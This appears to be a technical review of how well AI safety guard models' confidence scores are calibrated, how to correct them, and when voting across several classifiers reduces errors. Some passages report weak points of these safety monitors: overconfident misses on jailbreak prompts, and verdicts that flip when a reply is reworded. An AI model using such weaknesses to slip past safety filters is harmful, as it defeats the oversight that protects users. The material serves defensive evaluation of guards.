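A guard model's confidence score is usually too unreliable to trust without correction. In published tests, the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy is typically 9 to 29 percentage points. A developer with a hundred or more labelled texts from their own service can shrink the gap by fitting a single number to them. But this doesn't remove any errors at the usual threshold or make low confidence a better sign that a verdict is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from mid-sized models, and there is almost none on guards rounded to 4 bits.

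### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict being correct. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels a text with a harm probability of 0.9 "unsafe" with 90% confidence, and a text with a harm probability of 0.2 "safe" with 80% confidence. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. A classifier that is right on fewer of them is overconfident.

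Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Take 1,000 verdicts in three bins:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
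| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 10, or 9%. Researchers usually consider anything above 10% poor.

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still not help a reviewer find errors. If a classifier gives every verdict 80% confidence and is right on 80% of them, its ECE is zero, but a reviewer can't use the scores to choose which verdicts to check. Another classifier might have 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong. If it makes many errors, it is badly calibrated, but a reviewer can find every error by checking the verdicts below 97%. In both examples, the errors could be misses or false alarms. A developer therefore has to separately measure calibration, how well low confidence identifies errors, and how many of the errors are of each kind.

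### What ECE hides

Overconfidence on harmful texts can cancel out underconfidence on harmless ones when ECE is computed over both. Suppose a classifier gives every verdict 75% confidence, passes all of 100 harmless texts and flags only 50 of 100 harmful ones. It is right on 150 of 200 texts, or 75%, so its ECE is zero. But it misses half the harmful texts, and it is as confident in those misses as in its correct verdicts.

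The measured gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half the verdicts in a bin have 92% confidence and are always right, while the other half have 98% confidence and are right 90% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the bin shows no gap. Two narrower bins that separated these groups would each show a gap of 8 points.

Berta, Braun and colleagues explain in *V-ECE* (2026) that ECE also tends to come out too high, because chance produces gaps between confidence and accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model. At 90% confidence, the expected gap from chance alone is about 7 points in a bin of 10 texts and less than 1 point in a bin of 1,000. Berta and colleagues propose a method without bins, which fits a correction to part of the data and measures how much it improves the scores on the rest. The method can also separate overconfidence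 from underconfidence, which ordinary ECE combines. The main studies of guard models all use bins, so small differences between their figures mean little.

### Nine guards on twelve data sets

Liu and colleagues published the first broad audit of guard models' calibration in October 2024. They tested nine guards with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 12 public data sets. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% on prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter guard for replies) to 28.0% on replies.

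The averages hide large differences between test sets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts, and 33.8% on the OpenAI Moderation set. A developer can't assume that a guard that is well calibrated on one kind of text will be well calibrated on another.

On WildGuardMix prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had more than 90% confidence. Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful prompts and flagged only 4% of the harmless ones, so it is overconfident mainly in its "safe" verdicts.

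A high ECE can also come from underconfidence. Overconfidence alone can't push ECE above the error rate, since confidence can't exceed 100%. The original Llama Guard missed 13% of SimpleSafetyTests but had an ECE of 32.6%, so nearly 20 points of that must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence, which is a much less dangerous fault.

Calibration was far worse on jailbreak prompts. For the six guards that judge prompts, ECE averaged 21% on the ordinary prompt sets and 51% on adversarial prompts from HarmBench. WildGuard's ECE on the adversarial prompts was 34.9%, even though its F1 was 92.8. On chatbots' replies to the same attacks, ECE averaged only 20% across all nine guards, so the score for the reply is more reliable when attacks are likely.

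Even a score for the reply can partly reflect the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply a 63% chance of being safe after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. The share hardly changed for two guards that use separate instructions for prompts and replies.

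### Which way models err

*Safety-Flag* measures error direction, calibration and error ranking on the same texts. It draws about 200 texts from each of seven test sets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. The test sets are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis (unsafe prompts and conversations), Ethics (descriptions of moral and immoral actions), ToxiChat (offensive dialogue from Reddit, not to be confused with ToxicChat) and ToxiGen (statements about social groups).

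Six general models had to choose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag). Their confidence is calculated from the scores for the two letters. The last two columns show what happens if a person reviews the least confident half of the verdicts.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Errors, all verdicts | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
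| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of harmless texts, and OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B also has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models below 10 billion parameters, so choosing among them by calibration alone would select the model that misses the most harmful texts.

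*Safety-Flag* also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless texts. OLMo's ECE is 31% on harmful texts and 6% on harmless ones, and Llama's is 3% and 73%. These figures mostly reflect the error rates. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, because a harmful text with a harm probability of 0.3 is always wrongly classified as harmless, with 70% confidence.

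The error rates depend heavily on the wording of the question. Swapping which letter meant "flag" and which meant "don't flag" on three of the test sets cut Llama's average false-alarm rate from 88% to 37%, so much of its apparent strictness may be a preference for the letter A. On Ethics, OLMo missed 80% of harmful texts before the same swap and flagged 73% of harmless ones after it. A developer who uses a general model as a classifier should try both letter assignments before trusting its scores.

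#### Does low confidence pick out the errors?

For every model, human review of the less confident half of the texts catches more errors than review of a random half, which would catch about 50%. The less confident half contains 84% of the errors for Qwen2.5-32B and 76% for Gemma-2-9B, but only 62% for OLMo, despite OLMo's low ECE.

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings were better calibrated than the letter scores for every model, with an ECE of 4% to 19%, but they were worse at picking out errors. A developer who can read the letter scores should use them to choose texts for review.

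#### Guards compared with general models

*Safety-Flag* ran four guards on the same texts, leaving out Ethics because moral judgment isn't their task:

| Guard | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis, 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Average of the general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

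The guards raise fewer false alarms than the average general model and are better calibrated, but Llama-3.1-8B makes that average worse. On the same six test sets, Qwen2.5-32B has an ECE of about 14%, lower than that of Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets. ShieldGemma's many misses are partly due to its policy, which covers only four types of harm.

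The paper also compares the general models by the expected loss from their errors. When misses and false alarms count equally, Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest loss in most cases, but OLMo has the lowest when at most 5% of content is harmful. The comparison leaves out the option of running no classifier. With that option included, OLMo is not the best choice at any base rate or any weighting of errors. At a base rate of 1%, for example, OLMo is better than Qwen2.5-32B only if a miss counts as less than 19 false alarms, and better than no classifier only if a miss counts as more than 21. Because Llama Guard 3 has a lower false-alarm rate, it is worth running at a base rate of 1% once a miss counts as about 7 false alarms.

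### Confident errors in small and large guards

Lek and colleagues tested 13 guards, including four with at most 4 billion parameters. The table shows average ECE over seven test sets and ECE on one of them, PHTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the guard gave the correct label. It penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong verdict has a loss of 0.9 at 60% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

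| Guard | Parameters | Average ECE | ECE on PHTest | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 16.6% | 34.4% | 0.52 |
| | 4B | 14.2% | 26.3% | 0.49 |
| | 8B | 13.8% | 23.5% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian | 2B | 25.8% | 65.4% | 0.63 |
| | 5B | 11.8% | 29.5% | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 19.8% | 6.4% | 0.64 |
| | 9B | 11.9% | 13.4% | 0.40 |
| | 27B | 16.1% | 12.1% | 0.51 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 10.9% | 23.8% | 0.48 |
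| NemoGuard | 8B | 12.6% | 30.5% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 9.5% | 7.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 12.7% | 7.0% | 1.69 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 8B | 8.8% | 15.1% | 0.33 |

In all three families with several sizes, the smallest guard has the worst average calibration. For Qwen3Guard, most of the difference comes from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words. On the other six sets, the average calibration error is 13.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version and 12.2% for the 8-billion-parameter version. A small Qwen3Guard's confidence is therefore almost as reliable as a larger one's on most texts, but less reliable on prompts like those in PHTest. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which probably adds to its errors on such prompts.

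Llama Guard 4 shows why ECE alone isn't enough to judge confidence scores. Its ECE is about average, but its log loss is more than 2.5 times that of any other guard, so some of its wrong verdicts must have confidence scores near 100%.

LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model, had the lowest average ECE and log loss. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them given the label "safe", and again given the label "unsafe". It then chooses the label that gives the better reconstruction, instead of predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard gave few wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence, while Qwen3Guard gave substantially more despite ranking texts better.

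Sensitivity to particular phrases may be one cause of confident errors. Lek and colleagues revealed each XSTest prompt to the guards a tenth at a time. The harm probability from conventional guards often jumped from low to near 1 when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, whereas LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually.

ECE figures, like F1 scores, are hard to compare across papers. On OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and XSTest, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 7 to 8% in this study but about 14% in the audit by Liu and colleagues.

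#### Confidence that changes with the wording

A verdict with high confidence can still depend on wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model reword chatbot replies and tested six guards on the rewordings at 16-bit precision. At least one rewording changed the verdict for less than 1% of the replies that a guard had passed with at least 75% confidence. For replies flagged with at least 75% confidence, the figure was 75% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 50% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

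These last figures are rough because the guards flagged few of the replies with high confidence and the model that checked the rewordings was unreliable. In a separate test with standard settings, human raters found that only 64% of the sentence pairs the model accepted had nearly the same meaning. Some verdicts may therefore have changed because the rewording changed the reply's meaning.

On replies from BeaverTails, the small Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 28.7% and the larger one 25.6%. This difference is small compared with the gap between model families. Granite Guardian had an ECE of 4.7% at 2 billion parameters and 8.7% at 8 billion, while both sizes of ShieldGemma had an ECE of 48%.

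### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing the difference between the two verdict scores, d, by a fitted number T:

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

A logit difference of 4 normally gives a harm probability of 0.98. With a temperature of 4, it gives 0.73. Temperatures above 1 pull every probability towards 0.5, and those below 1 push them towards 0 or 1. To choose the temperature, a developer runs the classifier on labelled texts and picks the value that gives the lowest log loss.

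Dividing the difference by a positive temperature doesn't change its sign, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The texts also keep their order, so a reviewer would get the same ones to check. At other thresholds, verdicts can change. With a temperature of 4, a corrected probability of 0.8 corresponds to an uncorrected one of 0.996, so a developer who keeps a threshold of 0.8 will flag far fewer texts.

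The method worked well in *Safety-Flag*, which fitted T on half the texts and measured ECE on the other half. It was less effective in the study by Pinneri and Louizos:

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety-Flag*, general models | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
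| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |
| Pinneri and Louizos, guards | | | |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 5.0 | 28.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 5.0 | 25.6% | 17.4% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 1.1 | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 1.0 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 5.0 | 48.4% | 32.2% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 5.0 | 48.4% | 38.5% |

Pinneri and Louizos allowed no temperature above 5, and four of their six guards reached that limit, so a higher limit might have lowered those guards' ECE further. This wouldn't have made ShieldGemma useful on these texts, because it classified only 48% of them correctly. A very high temperature would lower its ECE to about 2% by bringing every confidence close to 50%, but the scores would then give almost no information about any individual text. For the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, which was already well calibrated,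 the correction made ECE slightly worse.

How well temperature scaling works depends on the texts used to fit the temperature. Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest and applied it to the other data sets. Average ECE on prompts fell from 21.1% to 20.5%, but all of that gain came from XSTest. On the other six prompt sets, the average rose from 22.0% to 22.1%. On replies, temperature scaling lowered ECE slightly for eight of the nine guards but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%.

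They then fitted temperatures on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data and tested them on the same collection's test set:

| Guard | Texts | No correction | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard | Replies | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
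| Llama Guard 2 | Replies | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A hundred examples of the right kind improved calibration more than 450 of the wrong kind, but most of the guards still had an ECE close to or above 10%. The very low ECE values in *Safety-Flag* also come from fitting and testing on the same mixture of texts, so they show how low ECE can get when the labelled texts resemble real use.

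Temperature scaling can't help much if the scores carry too little information. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for text and images. A fitted temperature reduced ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% for the guard that gives only a label. The other guard reasons before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

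### Contextual and batch calibration

Some guards are biased towards one verdict even when the input is blank. Given a prompt that contains only a space, WildGuard assigns "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while the stricter of two Aegis guards assigns it 29%. Contextual calibration is meant to remove this bias. It divides each verdict's probability by the probability the guard gives that verdict on a blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

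Contextual calibration divides a guard's probabilities for a text by its probabilities for a blank input, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It needs no labelled data. Suppose a guard gives a blank input 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", and a real text 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing gives 0.89 and 2.0, and rescaling gives a harm probability of 0.69, so the guard now flags a text that it used to pass. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, and it keeps the order of the texts.

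Batch calibration uses the guard's average probabilities on a batch of real, unlabelled texts in place of the blank input. This assumes that the two verdicts should be about equally common. If the average harm probability in a batch is 0.05, the method raises a text's harm probability from 0.2 to 0.83. That would be a poor correction for a service where harm really is rare.

These are average ECEs from the audit by Liu and colleagues, calculated from the results for individual guards because some of the published averages for adversarial texts don't match them. Six guards judged prompts and nine judged replies:

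| Method | Prompts | Replies | Adversarial prompts | Adversarial replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21.1% | 21.3% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on XSTest | 20.5% | 19.8% | 49.1% | 18.1% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 26.4% | 43.9% | 24.6% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 21.4% | 54.2% | 17.9% |

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for classifying prompts, where it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On replies, it raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%. The method estimates a guard's bias from a blank input, which is probably a poor stand-in for a long exchange between a user and a chatbot.

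The recommendation also depends on how many of the texts are harmful. Contextual calibration makes most of these guards flag more, which helps on test sets where every prompt is harmful. On plain HarmBench prompts, WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1%. On ToxicChat, where only 13% of the messages are toxic, its ECE rose from 19.8% to 39.0%, and three of the other five guards also got worse. ToxicChat is closer to ordinary use, so a developer should be wary of applying this correction without testing it on real messages.

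Batch calibration worsened the average ECE of all six guards on prompts. Its assumption fails badly on one-sided test sets. For example, WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench prompts rose from 6.3% to 30.6%. *Safety-Flag* tested neither method, so the evidence for both methods comes from this one audit.

### Correcting for the base rate

A score that is well calibrated on a balanced test set will be far too high where harm is rare. Suppose half of the test texts are harmful, and so are nine in ten of those that score 0.9 after calibration. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a text with that score is harmful fall from 9:1 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%.

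If nothing but the base rate changes, a developer can correct this by adding a constant to the score difference:

d′ = d/T + ln(π / (1 − π))

Here π is the base rate in real use, and T was fitted on balanced data. At a base rate of 1%, the constant is −4.6. Temperature scaling alone can't make this correction because it only rescales the differences. Batch calibration would move the scores in the opposite direction, because it raises every harm score when the average harm probability is low.

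The correction matters when a developer sets the threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.09. At a base rate of 1%, that corresponds to a score of about 0.91 on the balanced scale, so applying 0.09 directly to the balanced scores would flag far too much.

### Training a guard to be better calibrated

Fine-tuning can improve both a guard's calibration and its verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos trained guards, without safety labels, to give all rewordings of a reply about the same score. This lowered the ECE of the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 from 28.7% to 18.6%, and temperature scaling then lowered it to 12.0%. But the training raised ECE for both sizes of Granite Guardian, from 4.7% to 9.0% and from 8.7% to 13.0%, which is possible because scores that agree across rewordings can still all be too high or too low.

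*UniGuard* trained its 0.6-billion-parameter guard for calibration. The training penalizes large differences between the guard's confidence in a verdict and the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions of the same safety case, with a greater penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence. Every public guard in the study had an ECE above 30% on at least one of three test sets with unfamiliar formats or policies. On these sets, the training lowered the small guard's ECE by an average of 35 points. F1 also rose by 45 points, and making fewer errors can itself reduce overconfidence, so the calibration penalty may account for only part of the drop in ECE. On ordinary prompts and replies, ECE hardly changed.

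### How much of this applies to small quantized guards?

The guards in the audit by Liu and colleagues and the models in *Safety-Flag* all have at least 7 billion parameters. The evidence on small guards comes mainly from four of the 13 guards that Lek and colleagues tested, three of the six that Pinneri and Louizos tested at 16 bits, and *UniGuard*. None of these studies reports a guard's ECE before and after quantization. Qwen2.5-32B is the only model in *Safety-Flag* known to be quantized. It ran at reduced precision on four of the seven test sets, with no full-precision results for comparison.

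The closest evidence on quantization comes from small general models answering multiple-choice questions. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 18% at both 16 and 8 bits, 33% at 4 bits and 51% at 3 bits. From 16 to 4 bits, its average confidence stayed at 68% while its accuracy fell from 49% to 35%. The ECE of a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose less, from 24% at 8 bits to 28% at 4 bits. Asking each question with the options in four different orders and averaging the answers reduced the smaller model's ECE at 4 bits from 33% to 9%, but took four times as many runs.

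Developers can probably correct a quantized guard's confidence scores in the same way as a full-precision guard's. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that successfully recalibrated quantized models. The correction has to use scores from the quantized model, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends, because quantization changes how the scores are distributed. For example, a temperature fitted to the 0.6-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would probably leave its 4-bit version overconfident.

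## When should a vote among several classifiers reduce errors?

A vote reduces errors when its members are about equally accurate and tend to be wrong on different texts, but language models tend to be wrong on the same texts. In one test, nine large models carried about as much information as two independent ones, and in most of the comparisons below a majority vote did no better than the best single model in the group. The errors of weaker models seem to overlap less, so a vote may help small classifiers more than large ones, but published measurements rarely cover small safety classifiers.

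### The jury theorem

The case for voting rests on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than wrong, and the voters make their errors independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if three classifiers are each right on 80% of texts and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of texts and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With nine such classifiers, the majority is right on about 98%.

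Safety classifiers can violate every assumption behind these figures. One assumption is that each classifier is right more than half the time on harmful texts and also on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B, one of the general models in *Safety-Flag*, missed 54% of harmful texts and flagged 10% of harmless ones. A majority vote of three independent classifiers with those error rates would miss 56% of harmful texts and flag 3% of harmless ones, because voting makes the more likely answer even more likely.

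The calculation also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. If one classifier is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, a majority vote of the three is right only 86.8% of the time, even with independent errors, because the two weaker classifiers outvote the best one more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

The theorem assumes that each question has a right answer, but whether a crude joke counts as harmful depends on the policy. If three guards are trained on a stricter policy than the developer's, their majority vote will disagree with the developer's policy more consistently than a single guard would.

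Independence is the hardest assumption to meet, because it fails whenever some texts are harder than others. Suppose a quarter of all texts are hard, and each classifier is right on 95% of the easy texts and 35% of the hard ones, which makes 80% overall. Even if chance alone decides which classifiers fail on a given text, a majority of three is right on 99.3% of the easy texts but only 28.2% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 81.5%, far below the 89.6% it would reach if the classifiers' errors were independent across all texts. A majority of nine reaches 79.3%, slightly worse than one classifier alone, because the extra votes barely raise accuracy on easy texts and keep lowering it on hard ones.

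### How often do two classifiers miss the same text?

A vote can correct a miss only if another classifier catches the same text. For each harmful text, record a 1 for a classifier that misses it and a 0 for one that catches it. The product of two classifiers' records is 1 only when both miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the records is that average minus p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The error correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives:

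joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this formula for two safeguards that check the same input. If each classifier misses 20% of harmful texts, both miss 4% when their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 12% at r = 0.5 and 20% at r = 1. A developer who flags any text that either classifier flags therefore gets half as large a reduction in misses at r = 0.5 as at r = 0. The formula also works for false alarms, which have their own correlation.

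When two classifiers have different miss rates, their misses can overlap as much as possible even if the correlation between them is modest. If one classifier misses 10% and the other 40%, the correlation (r) can't exceed 0.41. At that value, the weaker classifier misses everything the better one misses, so adding the weaker one catches nothing new.

With three or more classifiers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail. Three classifiers that each miss 20%, with zero correlation between every pair, could all miss the same text from 0% to 4% of the time. The majority's miss rate would be 12% at the 0% end and 4% at the 4% end. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models were all wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17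 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

### Flagging on any, most or all votes

A developer also has to decide how many classifiers must flag a text before the ensemble does. Suppose three independent classifiers each miss 20% of harmful texts and flag 10% of harmless ones. If one flag is enough, the ensemble misses 0.2³ = 0.8% of harmful texts but flags 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of harmless ones. Requiring all three flags cuts false alarms to 0.1% but raises misses to 48.8%. Requiring a majority of two gives lower rates than a single classifier on both measures, with 10.4% of harmful texts missed and 2.8% of harmless ones flagged.

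A single classifier can also trade misses for false alarms by moving its threshold, so a vote is useful only if it does better than that. The last column below shows the miss rate of one of these classifiers with its threshold set to match the ensemble's false-alarm rate, assuming that scores for harmful and safe texts follow two bell curves of equal width. A correlation of 0.5 here means that the three classifiers give one shared verdict on half the texts and independent verdicts on the other half.

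| Error correlation | Flags needed | False alarms | Misses, ensemble | Misses, one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 27.1% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| 0 | Majority | 2.8% | 10.4% | 41.6% |
| 0 | All | 0.1% | 48.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | Any | 18.6% | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | Majority | 6.4% | 15.2% | 27.4% |
| 0.5 | All | 5.1% | 34.4% | 31.4% |

If the classifiers' errors are independent, flagging on any vote, on a majority or only on a unanimous vote easily beats moving one classifier's threshold. At a correlation of 0.5, majority voting still does, but flagging on any vote gains almost nothing and requiring all votes is worse than using one classifier. The exact figures depend on the assumed curves and on how the errors overlap. Catching more harm than its members is therefore little evidence that an ensemble which flags on any vote is better, since almost any classifier would catch more with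 a lower threshold.

### Averages, weights and learned combiners

Averaging the classifiers' harm probabilities preserves information about their confidence that a majority vote discards. If three classifiers give a text probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, a majority vote flags it, but the average is 0.38, so an ensemble that uses averaging passes it. This is an improvement if the third classifier's high confidence is justified.

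A vote among several classifiers often doesn't reduce errors. When probabilities are averaged, one overconfident classifier can outweigh two more reasonable estimates. Suppose three classifiers give a text probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.99 of being unsafe. The average is 0.56, so the ensemble flags the text. But if the third classifier is right on only 75% of the texts it scores at 0.99, its calibrated probability is 0.75, the average falls to 0.48 and the text passes. The fitted temperatures in *Safety-Flag* showed that the same raw score can correspond to quite different probabilities in different models, so each classifier's scores should be corrected separately before averaging.

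Adding the score differences gives a more extreme probability when the classifiers agree, because it treats each one as independent evidence. If three calibrated classifiers with independent errors each give a text a probability of 0.7 on balanced data, their odds of 7:3 multiply to 343:27, a probability of 0.93. If the three are near-copies, the combined probability should stay close to 0.7.

A weighted vote gives more accurate classifiers more weight. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the best weight for a classifier with accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)). In the earlier example, the classifier with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and the two with 70% accuracy get 0.85 each. The best classifier outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always matches its verdict and is right 90% of the time. Running that classifier alone would give the same verdicts with less computation.

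A learned combiner fits its weights to labelled examples, so it can also account for overlapping errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) examined the weights that such a combiner gave to 15 language models. Models whose errors were more independent tended to get larger weights (a rank correlation of 0.48), while individual accuracy was almost uncorrelated with weight (−0.08). With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance.

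### Why classifiers fail on the same texts

Many guards are built from the same earlier models. According to Choi and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 is built on Llama 3.1, WildGuard on Mistral 7B and ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, while the Aegis guards are versions of the original Llama Guard with further training. *ThinkGuard* (2025) reports that Aegis behaves much like Llama Guard, so including both in an ensemble is close to counting the same vote twice. Qwen3Guard, YuFeng-XGuard and UniGuard are all built on Alibaba's Qwen3.

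Using different base models helps less if the guards learned from the same labels. Li, Sarna and Lin (*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, 2025) fine-tuned eight language models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the same set of financial news. The models' errors correlated more widely than those of image classifiers that also shared a training set. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' similar design, though a set of difficult sentences would produce the same pattern.

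Training classifiers on the same teacher model's labels has a similar effect. Cruz Filho and colleagues trained their small classifiers to reproduce the labels of Llama Guard 3, including the wrong ones. According to *FanarGuard* (2025), the HarmBench classifiers were trained to match GPT-4's judgments. A vote between two classifiers trained on the same teacher's labels is unlikely to correct the teacher's errors.

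Some shared errors come from the labels. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) had large models label expressions of solidarity, a subjective task. Of the texts that Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen2.5 mislabeled, 61% were mislabeled by both.

The errors one model makes with high confidence may be the ones other models most often share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three other language models on 84 items that one model had misjudged with high confidence. The three models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, where about 121 would be expected. One explanation in the paper is that the label contradicts what the text clearly indicates, so models that follow the text are all marked wrong. If so, adding voters would only make the disagreement with the label more uniform.

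Other items are hard for every model because they lack information needed to answer them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 large models 305 multiple-choice questions, and all 15 got the same five wrong. One question depended on a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, one concerned a contested doctrine, and two had "both" or "none" as the right answer. A safety classifier that sees only one message from a long conversation also lacks context, and adding voters doesn't supply it.

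### Copies of one model at different precisions

Quantized copies of a model take little compute to run, but they are a poor source of extra votes because they repeat the original's errors or, if quantization has made them less accurate, add new ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on four-option questions. The 8-bit copy changed 5.0% of the 16-bit original's answers and was right on 49.5% of the questions, almost the same accuracy as the original. The 4-bit copy differed from the 8-bit copy on 50.6% of the questions, but it was right on only 36.8%.

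If the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions vote, the result is nearly always the 16-bit version's answer, because the 16-bit and 8-bit versions agree on 95% of the questions and together outvote the 4-bit version. The models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters in *Chinese Decision* would gain even less from such a vote. Quantizing them to 8 bits changed at most 1,240 of 307,900 decisions (0.4%) from wrong to right, and about as many from right to wrong.

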